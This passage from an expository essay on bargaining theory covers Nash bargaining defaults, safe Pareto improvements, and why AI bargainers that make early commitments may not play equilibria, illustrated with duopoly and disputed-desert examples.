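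These agents never hold talks that could fail, so it is unclear what their default outcome should be. A natural choice is the Nash equilibrium in which every agent pursues only its own goals. In one example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's payoff equals the total that both spend on her goal. Bob's goal has diminishing returns in each agent's location, so the first units Alice spends on it achieve a lot. By default, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. In the Nash bargaining solution, Alice spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and he spends about 3.15 on hers, which raises their payoffs to about 11.3 and 3.85.

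With more than two agents, this default can make a stable agreement impossible. In another of Treutlein's examples, three agents get 5, 5 and 15 in the Nash equilibrium. The first two could get 8 each by working together, which would leave the third with 5. The third agent won't accept less than its default of 15, and the first two won't accept less than 8 each, but no agreement gives all three that much. The third agent's equilibrium payoff is more than it can count on, because the other two could cooperate with each other. Treutlein suggests a default that allows for such side deals, which would give each agent 5 in this example.

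### Improving on a default that nobody can predict

To use the Nash solution, the parties must assign values to the default outcome, but they may have no idea what would happen if bargaining failed. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for deals that don't require such estimates. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties play that is certain to leave each of them at least as well off as default play would.

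In the duopoly, a binding agreement to produce 30 each is a safe improvement on all five market outcomes described earlier, because none of them gives either firm more than the 1,800 it would earn under the agreement. The firms don't need to forecast which outcome would have happened without it.

It is harder when the default might favour either side. In the main example of Oesterheld and Conitzer, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission of experts. If both countries have armies ready, the payoffs are these:

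| | Other claims | Other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| Refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

No fixed division is safe here, because either country might have got 2 by default. The countries could also leave their armies at home. If both then claim the desert, there is no war and each gets 1. But an armed country can invade an unarmed one, so neither will disarm alone. The safe improvement works as follows:

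1. Both countries order their commissions to choose between claiming and refraining without an army.
2. They tell the commissions to treat a double claim as if it were worth −5, although it is really worth 1.
3. Each order applies only if the other country gives the same one. Otherwise, the commission claims the desert with an army.

The commissions now face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, the countries get 1 each instead of −5, and every other result is unchanged. This follows if the commissions ignore options that are always worse and play games with identical payoffs in the same way. The second condition could fail if, for example, commissions claim more boldly when they know no army is involved.

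Some games have several safe improvements that favour different parties, which brings back the bargaining problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a party can accept whichever improvement the other side demands and usually still gain. Their *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to someone who must choose which game others will play.

### Why a bargainer may prefer not to look

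A party could try to avoid conflict by learning the other's commitment before making its own. The two would-be leaders of the duopoly show why it may not want to. Suppose each firm can either commit to 60 units without seeing the other's choice, or wait. A firm that waits will produce 30 if its rival has committed. If both wait, they play Cournot.

| | Other commits | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 0, 0 | 1,800, 900 |
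| Waits | 900, 1,800 | 1,600, 1,600 |

If a firm thinks its rival will wait with probability *p*, it expects 1,800*p* from committing and 1,600*p* + 900(1 − *p*) from waiting. Committing is better when *p* is above 9/11, or about 82 per cent. If each firm is 90 per cent sure the other will wait, both commit and earn nothing. Each acted sensibly given its beliefs, although waiting would have guaranteed it at least 900.

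According to DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), more sophisticated commitments don't remove the problem. Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each choose a program to bargain for them, and Bob can read Alice's program before choosing his own.

1. Alice expects that if Bob looks first, he probably intends to adapt to what he sees.
2. She therefore has a reason to write a program that demands more if he has looked.
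3. Bob foresees this. Looking would remove the risk of conflict, but it would probably get him a worse deal.
4. If he thinks that Alice is likely to give way, or that he could bear a conflict, he commits without looking.

Bob could instead commit blindly to a program that lowers its demands whenever they clash with Alice's. But this gives Alice a reason to demand more from such programs. In the duopoly, for example, a firm that promises to cut back to 30 whenever both firms commit to 60 gives its rival a strong reason to commit to 60.

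This argument holds only if Alice can detect that Bob has looked or see how his program would respond. Bob would lose nothing by looking in secret. The two sides therefore also compete over what each can observe. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lets agents open and close their information channels before they bargain. An agent might close its channel to show that an early demand can't influence it, though the other agent may do the same.

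### Whether to expect an equilibrium

DiGiovanni concludes that we should not expect AI bargainers to play Nash equilibria. They could choose among a vast range of conditional commitments, so they will start out uncertain about which program they need to best respond to. They also have an incentive to stay uncertain by not looking. DiGiovanni recommends treating each agent as an individual deciding under uncertainty, and asking what it would plausibly believe about the other and why. For the two firms, this means studying where their estimates of *p* come from.

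One objection is that rational agents can learn to predict each other from past play, as Kalai and Lehrer's players do. DiGiovanni replies that past play is limited evidence. The other agent has since revised the beliefs about its partners that guided its earlier choices, and the stakes may have been much lower then. This reply is convincing for a single high-stakes negotiation, where experience can even do harm. If two firms had each faced 20 other rivals and seen 19 of them wait, both would put *p* at about 95 per cent, and both would commit. The reply is weaker for agents that meet thousands of times in stable conditions, such as the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues, which often reached an equilibrium of the repeated game.

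A rational agent might also predict others by asking what it would do in their position. DiGiovanni thinks it more likely that agents fall into clusters, and that only those in the same cluster can predict each other accurately. Two agents can share a decision theory and still notice different evidence or model the problem differently. However, AI agents may often be copies of one model, and even slight resemblance could prevent a clash. If a firm treats its own choice as evidence of its rival's, and expects the two to match with a probability above 36 per cent, it does better to wait. Mutual waiting still isn't a Nash equilibrium of this game, because either firm could earn 1,800 by committing while the other waits. Reasoning alike may therefore help agents avoid conflict without making Nash equilibrium a better forecast of their behaviour.

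Evidence from people mostly contradicts the third objection, that real behaviour fits equilibrium models. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The standard equilibrium gives the second player almost nothing, but the journal version of Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper cites experiments in which people often split the sum equally. *Communicating Frames in Negotiations* (McGinn and Nöth, 2012) reports that bargainers share more information, and do so more honestly, than equilibrium predicts. This also suggests that strategic reasons for avoiding information have a limited effect on people.

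Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, put people, language models and specialised Bayesian agents in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents earned the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. Frequent rejections therefore don't show that a bargainer is choosing badly.

DiGiovanni's critique is a strong argument against using Nash equilibrium to forecast one-off bargains between agents that can commit early. The alternative is harder to use, because almost any result in the firms' game follows from some pair of beliefs. As with rationalizability, an analyst can predict little without a reason to think some beliefs are more likely than others, and DiGiovanni expects only coarse conclusions for now. An equilibrium can still be a sound default even if the bargaining is not in equilibrium,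 because if talks fail and neither firm is locked in, both can adjust their outputs over time to 40 each.

### When the prospect of a deal changes the default

A default is a poor baseline if the parties change it because they expect to bargain. In 1953 Nash analysed parties that choose what they will do if talks fail. In the duopoly, firm 1's share of the agreement rises with *d*₁ − *d*₂, so it gains from any threat that would hurt its rival more than itself. If the firms threaten to produce *q*₁ and *q*₂, this difference is

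(*q*₁ − *q*₂)(120 − *q*₁ − *q*₂).

Each firm does best by threatening to produce 60, whatever the other threatens. The default is then a price war in which neither earns anything. They still agree on 1,800 each, so the threats gain them nothing, but a breakdown now costs each firm 1,800 instead of 200.

Threats can also leave a party worse off than if it had never bargained. In an example from Treutlein, two players get 3 each in the Nash equilibrium, but one can threaten an action that would lower its own payoff by 1 and the other's by 6. If the default is the outcome of that threat, the Nash bargaining solution gives the threatened player 2.5 and the other 4.75. Treutlein doubts that such threats should count, because people often can't commit to carrying them out and rational agents might refuse to give in. The first doubt applies less to AI systems that can make credible commitments.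 In DiGiovanni's model, agents announce both their demands and what they will do if talks fail, so they choose the default as part of the bargaining.

A safe Pareto improvement can change the default too. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, warned in a 2026 research agenda that agents may make higher demands if they expect such an improvement to soften any conflict. Suppose the two firms agree that if both commit to 60, they will cut back to 55 each, earning 550 each instead of nothing. This could only help if their choices stayed the same, but the agreement also makes committing more attractive. A firm now prefers to commit if it thinks its rival will wait with a probability above 64 per cent, down from 82 per cent. A firm that puts the probability at 75 per cent would have waited without the agreement, but now it commits.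 If its rival waits, the agreement has left that rival with 900 instead of 1,600.

The countries avoid this problem if their commissions actually treat a double claim as a war. The firms could likewise leave the decision to programs that assign a double commitment a value of zero. The handover should come before any demands are made, because anyone making demands earlier would already expect a softer conflict.

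The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two conditions that a party might insist on before it joins a safe improvement:

- **Participation independence:** the other agent makes the same demands as it would if the party had not joined.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the other agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the party would not join.

An agent that demands 60 per cent of a resource whether or not its counterpart joins meets the first condition. It fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known that the counterpart would stay out. Researchers have not settled which condition agents would need to meet.

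*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies agents that do have beliefs about how the others will play. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, each of these agents prefers to join if participation independence holds and it doesn't expect agents that stay out to bargain harder against it. The agents also need to verify what the others would have done in other circumstances, which may be difficult. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) considers players that can credibly reveal how they would play by default and make commitments that depend on it. But a player that foresees this may change its default before revealing it.

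To value an agreement between two firms, an analyst therefore needs to know when they first expected to negotiate. If they had settled at 40 units each before anyone proposed talks, a profit of 1,600 each is a reasonable default. If they have since built extra capacity or written programs with the talks in mind, what they would do if talks broke down already reflects their bargaining positions.
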